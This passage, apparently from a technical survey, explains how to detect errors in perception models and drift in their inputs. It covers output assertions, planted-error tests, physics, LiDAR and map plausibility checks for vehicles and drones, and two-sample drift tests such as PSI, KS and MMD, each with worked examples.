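Kang and colleagues tested assertions on four tasks: labelling faces in television news, finding vehicles in a street video, finding vehicles around a self-driving car, and classifying heart rhythms. For each assertion, they inspected 50 randomly chosen flagged cases by hand.

| Assertion | What it flags | Flagged cases with a model error |
|---|---|---|
| News | One face changes identity, gender or hair colour within a scene | 100% |
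| Heart rhythm | The class changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| Flicker | An object vanishes and returns too quickly | 96% |
| Appear | A detection has no counterpart in nearby frames | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |

A sixth assertion, which compares a camera with a laser scanner (LiDAR), reached 98%. The remaining flicker and appear cases were also mistakes, but they came from the software that assigns identifiers rather than from the detector.

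The assertions also found errors that a confidence threshold would have missed. In the street video, some flagged errors ranked as high as the 94th percentile of all boxes by confidence. This percentile is harder to interpret for the flicker check, because a missing box has no confidence score. The researchers instead used the average score of the surrounding boxes, which measures the detector's confidence when it did detect the car.

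Fifty cases give only a rough estimate of precision. If 44 of 50 flagged cases are errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 94%. The news result comes from 50 hours of footage that a research lab already knew to be problematic. Precision could be lower on ordinary footage, where errors are presumably rarer.

The larger gap is recall, because someone who inspects only flagged cases never sees the errors that raised no flag. If a detector makes 1,000 errors and a check flags 50 of them and nothing else, the check has 100% precision but only 5% recall. The paper's one recall figure, in an appendix, is for errors by human labellers. The researchers checked all 469 boxes that a labelling company drew on frames from the street video and found 32 with the wrong class. An assertion that an object should keep its class from frame to frame flagged 4 of the 32, or 12.5%.

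### Planted errors and real ones

One way to measure a monitor's recall is to plant errors and count how many it finds. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested two monitors for driving scenes this way in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*. For the first, they divided the image into 54 regions and recorded where objects of each class appeared in the training labels, and at what sizes. The monitor flags a detection if its class never appeared in that region or if its size is outside the recorded range. For example, it flagged a traffic light that the detector had labelled as a van, because no van in that region had been so small.

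The other monitor tracks each object without using its class, then compares the classes the model assigned to it over time. A tracker that relied on the classes would treat a vehicle whose label changes from car to van as one vehicle leaving and another arriving.

The researchers randomly altered correct labels and boxes, and the monitors found all 180 changes of class, 109 of 112 lost objects, 47 of 50 wrong sizes and 27 of 34 wrong locations. They also ran the monitors on real detections from five driving scenarios and checked the alarms by hand. Their counts add up to 685 correct alarms out of 786, or 87%. Recall can't be calculated for these scenarios because they did not count the errors the monitors missed.

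The planted errors probably make the monitors look better than they are. A random change of class in one frame breaks the sequence by design. A real detector may label the same van a truck in every frame, which leaves no change of class for the monitors to detect.

A check's measured recall also depends on which errors are counted. *Strength Is Not Value* (2026) tests rules that find errors in data tables, such as a rule that rows with the same postcode must name the same town. This rule cannot expose a wrong town if no other row has the same postcode. The paper includes such "structurally invisible errors" in the denominator of recall, so they lower a rule's score even though the rule could never have found them. Operators need this figure because the errors a rule cannot find do as much damage as the ones it can.

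### Contradictory labels and an estimate of accuracy

Contradictions between labels can also reveal something about how often classifiers are wrong. Suppose a "city" classifier and an "animal" classifier both accept 6% of all phrases. If no phrase can be both, at least one classifier is wrong on each of those phrases, so

e_city + e_animal ≥ 6%,

where e is a classifier's error rate. At least one of the two therefore has an error rate of 3% or more. The contradiction doesn't show which one, and the rule has exceptions: Buffalo is a city in New York.

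Agreement between classifiers for the same category gives more information, at the price of stronger assumptions. Take three classifiers that answer the same yes-or-no question and whose errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂,

which rearranges to 2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). The three pairs give three equations for three unknown error rates. If classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of inputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then

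(1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

and e₁ is either 10% or 90%. Three classifiers that are usually wrong agree with one another exactly as often as three that are usually right.

In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) point out this ambiguity and resolve it by assuming that most of the classifiers do better than chance. Their method combines agreement with two kinds of logical constraint, mutual exclusion (no city is an animal) and subsumption (every cat is an animal). Each constraint becomes a rule about errors. For example, a classifier that accepts a phrase as a city is wrong if the phrase is really an animal.

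Every statement in a rule gets a truth value between 0 and 1, and a formula measures how badly the rule fails. For the mutual exclusion rule, the violation is

max(0, c + t − e − 1),

where c is the city classifier's output, t the current estimate that the phrase is an animal, and e the current estimate of the city classifier's error rate. With c = 0.9, t = 0.8 and e = 0.1, the violation is 0.6. The program can reduce it by raising e or by lowering t. It searches for the error rates and true answers that make the weighted total of violations across all the phrases as small as possible.

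They tested the method on 553,940 noun phrases with six classifiers and two sets of constraints. The gap between estimated and true error rates was 0.152 on one set and 0.180 on the other, against 0.229 and 0.291 for the best rival methods. The paper calls this measure a mean but defines it as a sum over the classifiers. If it is a sum, the estimates were off by an average of about 2.5 and 3 percentage points per classifier, which fits the abstract's claim of "within a few percent". If it is a mean, they were off by an average of about 15 and 18 points, too much to be of much use to an operator.

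The method also treats agreement as evidence of correctness, so any mistakes that all six classifiers share make the estimated error rates too low.

### Learning the rules from data

People can write down only the constraints they already know. *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that learns constraints instead. The model being checked gives each picture of a military vehicle a coarse label, such as "tank", and a fine one, such as "T-14", a type of tank. A learned rule has the form "if the model outputs this label and one of these conditions holds, the label is wrong". The conditions can be other labels from the same model or the outputs of additional models. The program uses labelled training data to pick the conditions that give the highest F1 score for detecting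 errors.

The program recovered most of the true hierarchy. On three image collections its rules detected errors with F1 scores of 0.83, 0.78 and 0.66, compared with 0.80, 0.69 and 0.64 for a neural network trained to predict the errors directly. Some of this success comes from the additional models, so the scores don't measure how well errors can be detected from contradictory labels alone.

The simplest way to handle a flagged output is to withhold it, and Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, worked out when that helps. Suppose a model labels 100 cars as Toyotas and 80 of the labels are right. A rule flags 10 of them because the model also labelled those cars as American, and 7 of the 10 are wrong. Withholding the 10 leaves 77 correct labels out of 90, so the precision of the "Toyota" label rises from 80% to 85.6%. Precision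 rises exactly when errors are more common among the flagged outputs (here 70%) than among all outputs with that label (20%). But the system has also lost 3 real Toyotas, and withholding outputs can never increase the share of Toyotas that the model finds.

Correcting the label is harder than detecting the error. If the 7 wrongly labelled cars are 4 Dodges and 3 Fords, relabelling all 10 as Dodges gives only 4 correct labels. Relabelling them would make the "Dodge" label less reliable unless it was already wrong at least 60% of the time.

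Shakarian and colleagues also argue that a logical contradiction signals an error whatever the distribution of inputs. The check therefore has an advantage over drift detection: it needs no reference window and still works after the inputs have changed. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2025) applies learned rules in this way to several models working in unfamiliar surroundings. The method searches for a set of their outputs that the system can accept without contradiction, and the paper reports better results than any single model on numerous test sets. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) describes a similar method with only one hand-written constraint, that an object cannot belong to two classes. The learned rules cover everything specific to the scene.

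### Consistent errors pass

All these checks have the same weakness, which the growth-rate check on bone age shows clearly. It compares two estimates for one child, taken a year apart. If e₁ and e₂ now stand for the errors of the two estimates, then

f(x₂) − f(x₁) = (y₂ − y₁) + (e₂ − e₁).

If the model adds a year to both estimates, the errors cancel when the two are compared. A boy whose bone age goes from eight to nine gets estimates of nine and ten, so his growth looks normal.

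Kricheli and colleagues report how often the model's fine label was wrong and on how many images the fine and coarse labels contradicted each other. These figures give a rough measure of how many errors are consistent. Dividing the number of contradictions by the number of wrong fine labels gives the largest share of wrong fine labels that contradictions could reveal, since some contradictions may come from a wrong coarse label instead.

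| Image collection | Test images | Wrong fine labels | Contradictions | Largest share revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 1,621 | 740 | 126 | 17% |
| ImageNet (50 classes) | 2,100 | 299 | 25 | 8% |
| OpenImages (36 classes) | 12,002 | 5,079 | 362 | 7% |

In most errors, then, the model confused one tank with another tank and correctly called it a tank.

They also retrained the model to respect the learned constraints. On the military vehicles, accuracy on fine labels rose from 54% to 62% and the number of contradictions fell from 126 to 87, but the contradictions could now reveal at most 14% of the remaining errors. On OpenImages, that share fell from 7% to 4%. A check will probably catch less after a model has been trained to pass it.

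In the extreme case, the detector never reports an object, which leaves no output to compare. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tried to detect such misses from the activity inside a LiDAR detector's layers over four frames, rather than by checking its outputs. Their results still show how hard misses are to detect. In 918 of 6,019 test frames, the detector missed or badly misplaced at least one road user in the corridor ahead. To catch 95% of those frames, the monitor also had to flag 75.9% of the frames without a miss, so only about 18% of its alerts would be real, compared with the 15% of all frames that contain a miss. A monitor based on the detector's confidence did worse than flagging frames at random, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and so have higher top scores.

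### Adding a check after each failure

Defenders of hand-written checks can reply that the set of checks grows. Kang and colleagues observe that many machine learning models' errors are the same kinds of mistake recurring, and they envisage a shared database to which anyone on a team can add an assertion. An engineer who notices the detector drawing three boxes around one car can write an assertion that flags the next such case in 14 lines of code (28 with helper functions). This is a good argument, but it applies only to errors that people have noticed.

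But somebody has to notice the error first, and a consistent error gives them little reason to look. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, tested how much the earlier checks had missed. They took a detector's output on five driving scenes and removed every error that the flicker, appear and multibox assertions had found. Their system, Fixy, then ranked the rest by how suspicious it looked. Of its top ten candidates per scene, 82% were real errors, including some to which the detector had given a confidence as high as 95%. Many were tracks that lasted more than two frames without gaps, so they broke none of the earlier rules.

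Fixy finds such errors because the engineer names only the quantities to measure, such as an object's volume and speed, and the system learns from existing labels which values are usual. It gives a low probability to a "truck" whose boxes overlap from frame to frame but keep changing size, although nobody wrote a rule for that case.

Fixy can also look for objects that human labellers missed, by searching for plausible tracks that only a model has found. The researchers audited one 15-second scene completely and found 24 missing objects. Fixy's top ten candidates for each class included 18 of them, a recall of 75%. This result measures performance on real errors, which is rare in this field, but it covers only one scene and errors made by people.

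Learned distributions don't remove the weakness either. If the detector labels a van as a truck throughout, and the van's volume and speed are common among trucks, every quantity that Fixy measures looks ordinary. Adding checks also raises the number of false alarms. Thirty checks that each fire wrongly on 0.1% of outputs can together raise false alarms on up to 3%. If the model is wrong on 1% of outputs, there could be three false alarms for every real error, even if the checks caught every error.

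## Checking outputs against physics, maps and other sensors

A laser scan, a map or a law of physics can expose an error even if a detector repeats it in every frame, because this evidence does not come from the detector. A program works out what else should be true if the model's output is right, compares that with the outside evidence, and raises an alert if the mismatch exceeds a tolerance.

Most examples come from vehicles and drones, which carry several sensors and move among objects that obey simple mechanics. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, list "lack of plausibility" among five limitations of the neural networks in self-driving cars. A network can assign high confidence to an output that breaks physical laws, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. They followed the hazard analysis in ISO 26262,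 a safety standard for car electronics, and derived safety goals that include checking the plausibility of the perception system's outputs.

### The radar echo a car should produce

In *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026) check the heading of a nearby car, which is the direction it points. A wrong heading can cause errors in the software that predicts a collision and decides whether to brake or prepare the airbags.

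A radar emits radio waves and turns the echoes into a cloud of points, each with a position, a strength and a speed towards or away from the sensor. A neural network converts one cloud, called a frame, into a box with a centre, a length, a width and a heading. The network uses only that frame because a car may appear too suddenly for the system to track it.

1. Work out which sides of the box face the radar.
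2. Divide the box into 10 cm squares and keep the outer three rows on each side, since radar reflections typically come from the outer 30 cm of a car.
3. Predict how many points each square should produce and how strong they should be. Both fall with distance, and the strength also depends on the angle at which the waves hit the surface. Wheels get extra points, because parts of a rolling wheel move at anything from zero to twice the car's speed and the radar separates echoes by speed.
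4. Sort the measured points into the same squares and compare the two patterns.
5. Rotate the box by each whole number of degrees from −10 to +10, repeat the first four steps, and keep the rotation with the best match.

The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. Work here is the share moved multiplied by how far it moves. Suppose one side of the car had only three squares.

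| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Distance from expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of points | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Measured, case A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Measured, case B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

To get from the expected pattern to case A, we move 0.3 of the points by one square, so the distance is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 squares. For case B, we move the same share by two squares, so the distance is 0.6 squares, or 6 cm. If we added up the differences square by square instead, we would get 0.6 in both cases and would not see that B is further from the expected pattern.

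The program scales the patterns to sum to one each before comparing them, so the total number of points doesn't affect the distance. A side that returned half the expected points in the right proportions would have a distance of zero.

For each rotation, the program calculates three such distances, for the number of points, their strength, and their position relative to the centre of the measured cloud. It averages each distance over the four sides and three rows, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 across the 21 rotations, and adds the three together to give a score between 0 and 3, where lower is better. In one test frame, the network's own heading scored about 1.7. A rotation of 6 degrees scored lowest and also fitted the points visibly better.

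The data are real recordings from a stationary radar in an indoor test hall, where a single test car drove planned routes. The researchers used 7,324 frames to train the network and tune the physical model, and kept 1,192 others for the test.

| Heading error on the test frames | Network alone | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | 3.50° | 2.84° |
| 95th percentile | 11.16° | 9.37° |
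| Frames off by less than 2° | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Frames off by 5° or more | 23.7% | 15.9% |

The standard deviation of the errors fell by about 19%, an improvement that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the physical model is itself imprecise. When Engert and colleagues gave it the true boxes for the 7,324 frames, it rotated them by 3.35 degrees on average, although it should have left them unchanged.

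That imprecision matters if we want an alert as well as a correction. The study sets no alert threshold and reports no false alarm rate. If the rotations of the true boxes follow a bell curve with the reported bias and spread, flagging frames whose best rotation is more than 5 degrees would flag about a quarter of correct headings. The score can't easily replace this rule, because it is rescaled within each frame. Rescaling removes the information about how well the best rotation fits, and even a box in the wrong place could have a best rotation.

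### Laser points and the laws of motion

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) combines two checks on the list of objects a car's perception system reports.

The first uses LiDAR. The program removes laser points from the road surface, sorts the rest into a grid of cells half a metre wide, and gives each cell a probability of being occupied. If no cell inside a reported object's box reaches 0.8, the object probably isn't there. If a cell above 0.8 lies outside every reported box, the system has probably missed something. An object reported in the wrong place can cause both alerts at once.

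The second check uses only the object's recent history. From two successive reports, δt seconds apart, the program calculates

acceleration = (v₂ − v₁) / δt

and a turn rate in the same way, and uses them to predict where the object should now be. It raises an alert if the acceleration or braking exceeds 7 m/s², if the object turns faster than 90 degrees in 0.2 seconds, or if the predicted and reported positions differ by more than the measurement errors can explain. For example, a car that goes from 10 to 13 m/s in a tenth of a second has apparently accelerated at 30 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. Allowing for an uncertainty of 1 m/s in each speed, the smallest jump this rule is sure to catch is 7 × 0.1 + √2 × 1 ≈ 2.1 m/s.

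The researchers tested the monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator, with one scene of pedestrians crossing a residential street and another at a busy junction. They added errors to the simulator's true list of objects and counted how many of the errors the monitor found. The last column below gives their estimate of the size at which an error typically becomes dangerous.

| Error added | Check that finds it | Smallest size found reliably | Typically dangerous from |
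|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting position error | LiDAR | 0.7 m | 1 m |
| Brief position error | Both | 0.4 m (motion check) | 1 m |
| Brief speed error | Motion | 2 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Lasting speed error | Motion | 6 m/s | 3 m/s |

The two checks complement each other. Only the LiDAR check can find a lasting position error, because the object's motion stays smooth, and only the motion check can find a speed error, because the LiDAR grid contains no speeds. False alarms were rare. The LiDAR check raised none until the position noise reached about 0.3 m, and the motion check's false alarm rate stayed below 0.5%. Both checks ran in under 20 milliseconds on a low-power processor of the kind that manufacturers can certify for safety functions.

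They also tried the LiDAR check on recorded scans from nuScenes, again with added position errors, and recall levelled off at about 90% because other objects hid some of the targets. None of these tests involved a neural network, so the figures only measure how well the check detects planted errors. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) builds plausibility checks into the software that merges detections from several sensors. Its tests also use planted faults, added in simulation, but these imitate faults seen in experiments with real roadside sensors.

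*Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) describes a later monitor from the same laboratory that focuses on missed objects. It starts with a simple rule that any laser point well above the road and below the height of the car's roof probably belongs to an obstacle. Two neural networks then help judge the unclear points. They can add obstacles but can't delete one that the height rule has found, so a gap in their training data can't make the monitor miss an object that shows clearly in the scan. The researchers report a miss rate below 0.2% and a false alarm rate below 2%. Both figures depend on the assumption that LiDAR returns points from every relevant object in view. In the Lyft driving dataset, more than 99.8% of relevant objects had more than two points, and those with none were completely hidden.

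### A camera and a LiDAR that must agree

A car can also run two complete detectors on different sensors and compare their outputs. One such check is the camera and LiDAR assertion from Kang and colleagues, where 98% of the inspected flags were real errors. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a fuller version. Its monitor uses the car's speed and steering angle to calculate a region of interest around the car, and discards every object outside it. The monitor then compares each remaining camera object with each LiDAR object by class, distance, width and height. Two objects match if every difference is below its threshold. If an object is still unmatched when its time limit expires, the monitor reports that the sensors disagree.

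The tests used live sensors on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in a laboratory. The monitor reported agreement when only the LiDAR detected a wooden dummy outside the region, and disagreement when only the LiDAR detected the dummy inside it. It also reported agreement when both sensors detected a traffic light inside the region. These are the intended results, but three scenes are too few to estimate an error rate.

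The rule for empty lists is more worrying. If neither detector reports anything, the monitor counts this as agreement, so it gives the same result when both detectors miss a pedestrian as when the road is empty.

### Heads, wheels and licence plates

*Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) describes a check that uses knowledge of what people and cars are made of instead of a second sensor. When a detector draws a box and labels its contents a person, the check does the following.

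1. Cut out the part of the image inside the box and resize it.
2. Convert it to a picture of edges, which removes colour and most effects of lighting.
3. Let a small network score the presence of ten parts: head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars.
4. Let a second small network choose a class from those ten scores alone.
5. Raise an alert if this class differs from the detector's.

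This design is called a concept bottleneck because the second network receives information about the image only through ten named concepts. An engineer can therefore see why an alert fired, for instance because the "person" had no head, arms or legs.

The researchers first trained the check on Broden, a collection of images with labelled parts, and applied it unchanged to a detector running on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. It caught only 4% of the cases where the detector reported a person who apparently wasn't there, and 12% of the equivalent cases for cars. On KITTI, a set of recorded street scenes, they also tried fine-tuning the check on the detector's mistakes. False detections in the KITTI test include badly placed boxes around real objects.

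| False detections on KITTI | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, unchanged check | 96% | 7% |
| Cars, fine-tuned check | 81% | 56% |
| Pedestrians, unchanged check | 83% | 1% |
| Pedestrians, fine-tuned check | 72% | 95% |

The fine-tuned figures are much better, but fine-tuning gives up part of what Keser and colleagues wanted, which was a check that works with any detector and needs no rebuilding when the detector changes. They had to use ground truth to sort one detector's boxes on about 3,700 images into right and wrong, and an engineer might have to repeat this after each detector update.

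The check can't find missed objects, since without a box there is nothing to cut out. It is debatable how much this matters. In 2021, Buerkle and colleagues treated missed objects as the danger and ghosts mainly as a source of uncomfortable braking. Keser and colleagues reply, in effect, that braking hard for a ghost can cause a rear-end crash.

### A map under a drone

A drone can carry only a few sensors because their weight and power use shorten its flight, but it can store a map. *A Concept for Increasing Trustworthiness in Deep Learning Perception for UAS*, by Schmidt, Rüter and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, proposes comparing the output of a drone's vision system with a certified map.

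One network labels every pixel of the camera image as street, building or background. Satellite positioning can be off by up to 5 metres, so the program slides the labelled image over a slightly larger piece of the map until it finds the best fit. Then it compares the two pixel by pixel. A pixel gets a plausibility of 0 if the labels differ. If they agree, it gets a weight that falls from 1 at the centre of an object to 0 near its edges, where segmentation networks often make mistakes. A correctly labelled pixel at the edge of a roof can therefore get the same value as a pixel whose label contradicts the map.

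Cars and people are not on the map, so a second check tests whether they are in a likely place. Engineers fill a table with likelihoods, such as 80% for a person on a pavement and 10% for a person on a building. The program averages the entries for everything near the detected object. A person with both a pavement and a building within 3 metres scores (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45.

The formula averages only the nonzero entries. Suppose the table gives a car 0.9 beside a street and 0 on a lake. A "car" detected on a lake next to a street would then score 0.9, because the formula ignores the zero for the lake. Schmidt and colleagues describe this formula as one option among many and call their manually chosen likelihoods somewhat arbitrary. The design is still a concept and has not yet been tested numerically. It has no alert threshold and passes its plausibility values to the software that plans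 the drone's route.

### When the reference is wrong or out of date

All these checks measure disagreement, but they don't show which side is wrong. Schmidt and colleagues point out that rivers flood and people rebuild houses. The drone carries a camera partly to notice such changes, but the map check is misleading where they occur. If a new building stands where the map shows grass, a network that labels the building correctly gets a plausibility of 0, while one that labels it as grass gets a high plausibility because it agrees with the map.

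Ground-truth labels can also be wrong. Keser and colleagues examined more than 50 apparent false detections that their check had not flagged. Most had been counted as false because the COCO labels were missing, inaccurate or inconsistent. The detector had found a real person whom no human had labelled. The measured recall of 4% is therefore probably too low, though nobody knows by how much.

A reference may also be accurate only under the conditions in which it was measured. The radar check uses reflection strengths for the wheels and body of one test car, and Engert and colleagues say its settings are specific to their sensor. A lorry or a different radar would probably need new values. Without them, the check might change headings that were already right.

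### When the model and the check fail together

Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and a LiDAR check fails to notice 5% of pedestrians. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(check misses, given that the detector misses).

If the failures are independent, the second factor is 5%, and both miss 0.05% of pedestrians, or 50 in 100,000. If the check fails whenever the detector does, the second factor is 100%, and both miss 1%, or 1,000 in 100,000. The check then catches none of the pedestrians the detector misses, even though its own miss rate is still 5%.

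A shared cause can bring us close to the bad case even when neither system influences the other. Suppose one pedestrian in ten appears in fog and both systems are perfect in clear weather. In fog, the detector misses 10% and the check independently misses 50%. The overall miss rates are still 1% and 5%, but both systems miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5% of all pedestrians, ten times the 0.05% expected if their failures were independent overall.

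Fog can make a checker much less accurate. When Keser and colleagues added artificial fog to their test images, the accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck on people fell from 89.3% to 34.6%. The accuracy of a version that works on edges fell only from 87.4% to 84.7%, but artificial snow reduced it to 65.4%. Such weather would often impair the detector too, since both use the same image. Radar is less sensitive to bad weather, so it is a better check on a camera in these conditions.

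Shared training data or equipment can also cause a model and its check to make the same error. Aslam and colleagues' two detectors use different sensors but the same network design, YOLO Nano, and the distances in both lists apparently come from one LiDAR point cloud. An error in that cloud could shift both lists equally, so they would still match. The radar check and its network use the same points and were trained on the same 7,324 frames. The concept-based check is more independent, at least before fine-tuning, because its training images come from a different collection. The height rule in *Safe Perception* is even less vulnerable to gaps in training data because it was not trained.

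Tests with planted errors tend to hide this problem. When researchers add errors to randomly chosen objects, they measure how often the check misses errors in general. The formula above needs the miss rate on the detector's actual errors, which often involve distant, dark or partly hidden objects that are probably also harder for the check. Buerkle and colleagues (2021) found 90% recall at the junction and expect it to be higher with a real perception system, because such a system would not list the hidden objects whose errors the LiDAR missed. Recall would rise, but the figure could mislead, because neither the perception system nor the LiDAR can see a pedestrian behind a parked van.

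### When a harmful error fits inside the tolerance

In the table of planted errors above, the motion check clearly fails in one case. It reliably finds lasting speed errors only from 6 m/s, although an error of 3 m/s is typically dangerous. If a pedestrian moves at 3 m/s but the system always reports them as standing still, the reported speed never changes, so the calculated acceleration is zero. After 0.1 seconds the pedestrian is 0.3 m from the predicted position. Buerkle and colleagues' theoretical analysis uses an uncertainty of 0.1 m in each coordinate and 1 m/s in the speed. With these values, the check allows a gap of about 0.3 m, so it can miss this error.

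An engineer can't solve this by reducing the tolerance, because ordinary measurement noise would then set off the alarm. A workable tolerance has to be larger than the differences that occur when the output is right and smaller than the smallest harmful error. Such a tolerance exists for lasting position errors but not for lasting speed errors. The radar check has the same problem, because it often rotates a correct heading by as much as it would need to rotate one with a troubling error. So does the bone-age check, with its 4-year margin.

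A more precise reference or a longer observation makes such errors easier to detect. With grid cells of 0.2 m instead of 0.5 m, the LiDAR check detected position errors as small as 0.4 m instead of 0.7 m. For the pedestrian, waiting a full second helps because the gap grows to 3 m while the uncertainty grows more slowly. But a car may not be able to wait that long, and the prediction is less reliable if the pedestrian actually starts or stops during that second.

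Whether an error is harmful also depends on the situation. A one-metre error can place a pedestrian on the pavement instead of in the road, but it hardly matters for a parked car 80 metres away. For this reason, Buerkle and colleagues say that no universal threshold exists. Aslam and colleagues take their thresholds from a hazard analysis and ignore objects outside the region of interest. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that learns from recorded driving data how often a detector fails under conditions such as "clear, city street, daytime". Engineers then approve a condition for use only if the probability that an error there leads to a hazardous situation stays below a chosen limit. This allows many harmless errors and few dangerous ones, as a tolerance should, but someone still has to decide how many dangerous errors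 are acceptable.

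## Detecting changes in inputs and outputs

A drift detector needs only a record of past data, not a map, second sensor or law of physics. Any operator who stores the model's inputs and outputs can run one.

### Two windows and a threshold

The usual tool is the two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, a survey of drift detection without labels, divide the work into four stages:

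1. Collect a reference window of past data and a current window of recent data.
2. Summarise each window, for instance as a histogram.
3. Compute a statistic, a number that measures how much the two summaries differ.
4. Convert that number to a common scale, usually a p-value, and compare it with a threshold.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05, so it should raise a false alarm in 5% of the comparisons where nothing has changed. A formula gives the p-value for some statistics, but for others a program runs a permutation test, which pools the cases from the two windows, splits them at random into two new groups and recomputes the statistic. After 1,000 random splits, the p-value is roughly the share that produced a difference at least as large as the real one.

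The choice of reference window affects which changes the test can find. A fixed window, such as the first month after release, stays the same until someone resets it. A sliding window moves forward with the data, so the test might compare this week with last week. Suppose a slowly degrading scanner raises the average bone-age estimate by half a month every week. A test that compares each week with the one before will probably never flag such a small change, but a comparison with a fixed window from a year ago would show a difference of 26 months. However, ordinary seasonal changes can cause alarms with a fixed window, for instance if more teenagers come to the clinic in the school holidays.

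### Four measures of difference

Suppose the hospital compares 1,000 bone-age estimates from a reference day with 1,000 from today, and groups them into three ranges, or bins.

| Estimated bone age | Up to 8 years | 8 to 12 years | Over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference day | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Today | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The population stability index (PSI), which banks use widely in credit scoring, adds up one term per bin. If p is a bin's old share and q its new share, then

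PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p).

The first bin contributes 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041, the second contributes nothing, and the third contributes −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022. The total is about 0.063. By convention, many teams raise an alarm at 0.2, so this change would not raise one.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance needs no bins. Let F(z) be the share of values in a window that are at or below z. The distance is the largest gap between the two windows' shares:

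D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

At 8 years the shares are 20% and 30%, and at 12 years they are 50% and 60%, so the distance is at least 0.10. For windows of n and m cases, the 5% threshold is approximately

1.358 × √((n + m) / (n × m)),

which is 0.061 for 1,000 against 1,000. The KS test therefore raises an alarm about the change that PSI let through. The two thresholds have different meanings. The KS threshold depends on the number of cases and marks the point where chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The PSI threshold of 0.2 is a convention about how large a change has to be before anyone should care.

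KS and PSI handle one column of data at a time, so they can miss a change in how columns go together. Suppose half the homes in an estate agency's data are flats and half are cottages, and half are in the city and half in the country. If all the flats used to be in the city and now half of them are in the country, with the cottages making up the difference, neither column's distribution has changed. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead. It starts from a kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two cases, such as e raised to the power −(distance² / σ), where σ sets the scale. Identical cases score 1 and very different ones score near 0. Then

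MMD² = (average similarity within old) + (average similarity within new) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new).

If the averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, the result is 0.18. If nothing has changed, old cases resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. A permutation test gives the p-value.

The last method trains a classifier to tell old data from new. A program labels every case "old" or "new", trains the classifier on half of them and tests it on the other half. If the two windows come from the same distribution, the classifier should do no better than chance, with an accuracy near 50%. With 1,000 test cases, half of them old, an accuracy above about 53% is significant at the 5% level. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses a version that obtains the p-value by permuting the labels. With this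 method, an engineer can also look at the cases that the classifier most confidently identified as new and often learn what has changed.

### How much data a window needs

When the window is small, sampling noise hides real changes. For example, suppose the hospital's bone-age estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years, and a fault shifts all of them by the same amount. The last column below shows the shift at which the KS distance equals its threshold.

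| Cases in each window | 5% KS threshold | Shift in the average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 | 17.5 months |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 5.5 months |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 1.7 months |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 5 days |

Finding a change half as large takes about four times as much data. With 1,000 images a day, the hospital can compare single days and find shifts of about half a year, or wait ten days and find shifts of less than two months. With a million cases, at the bottom of the table, even a shift of five days is statistically significant, though it has no medical importance.

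Changes that affect only some cases are harder to find. If a share s of today's images comes from a new source and the rest are as before, the KS distance can be at most s, however strange the new images are. For example, if a clerk mistakenly sends the model 50 foot X-rays among 950 hand X-rays, the true distance is at most 0.05. This is below the threshold of 0.061, so the test will often miss the mistake. For a fault that affects 1% of images, each window needs about 37,000 cases before the true distance can reach the threshold. A small classifier that separates hands from feet could flag the first foot X-ray.

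Hinder and colleagues explain that no detector can catch all drift, because for any sample size there can be a change too small to detect. They therefore concentrate on limiting false alarms, and add that missing a very mild drift usually does less harm.

### Pixels, features or model outputs

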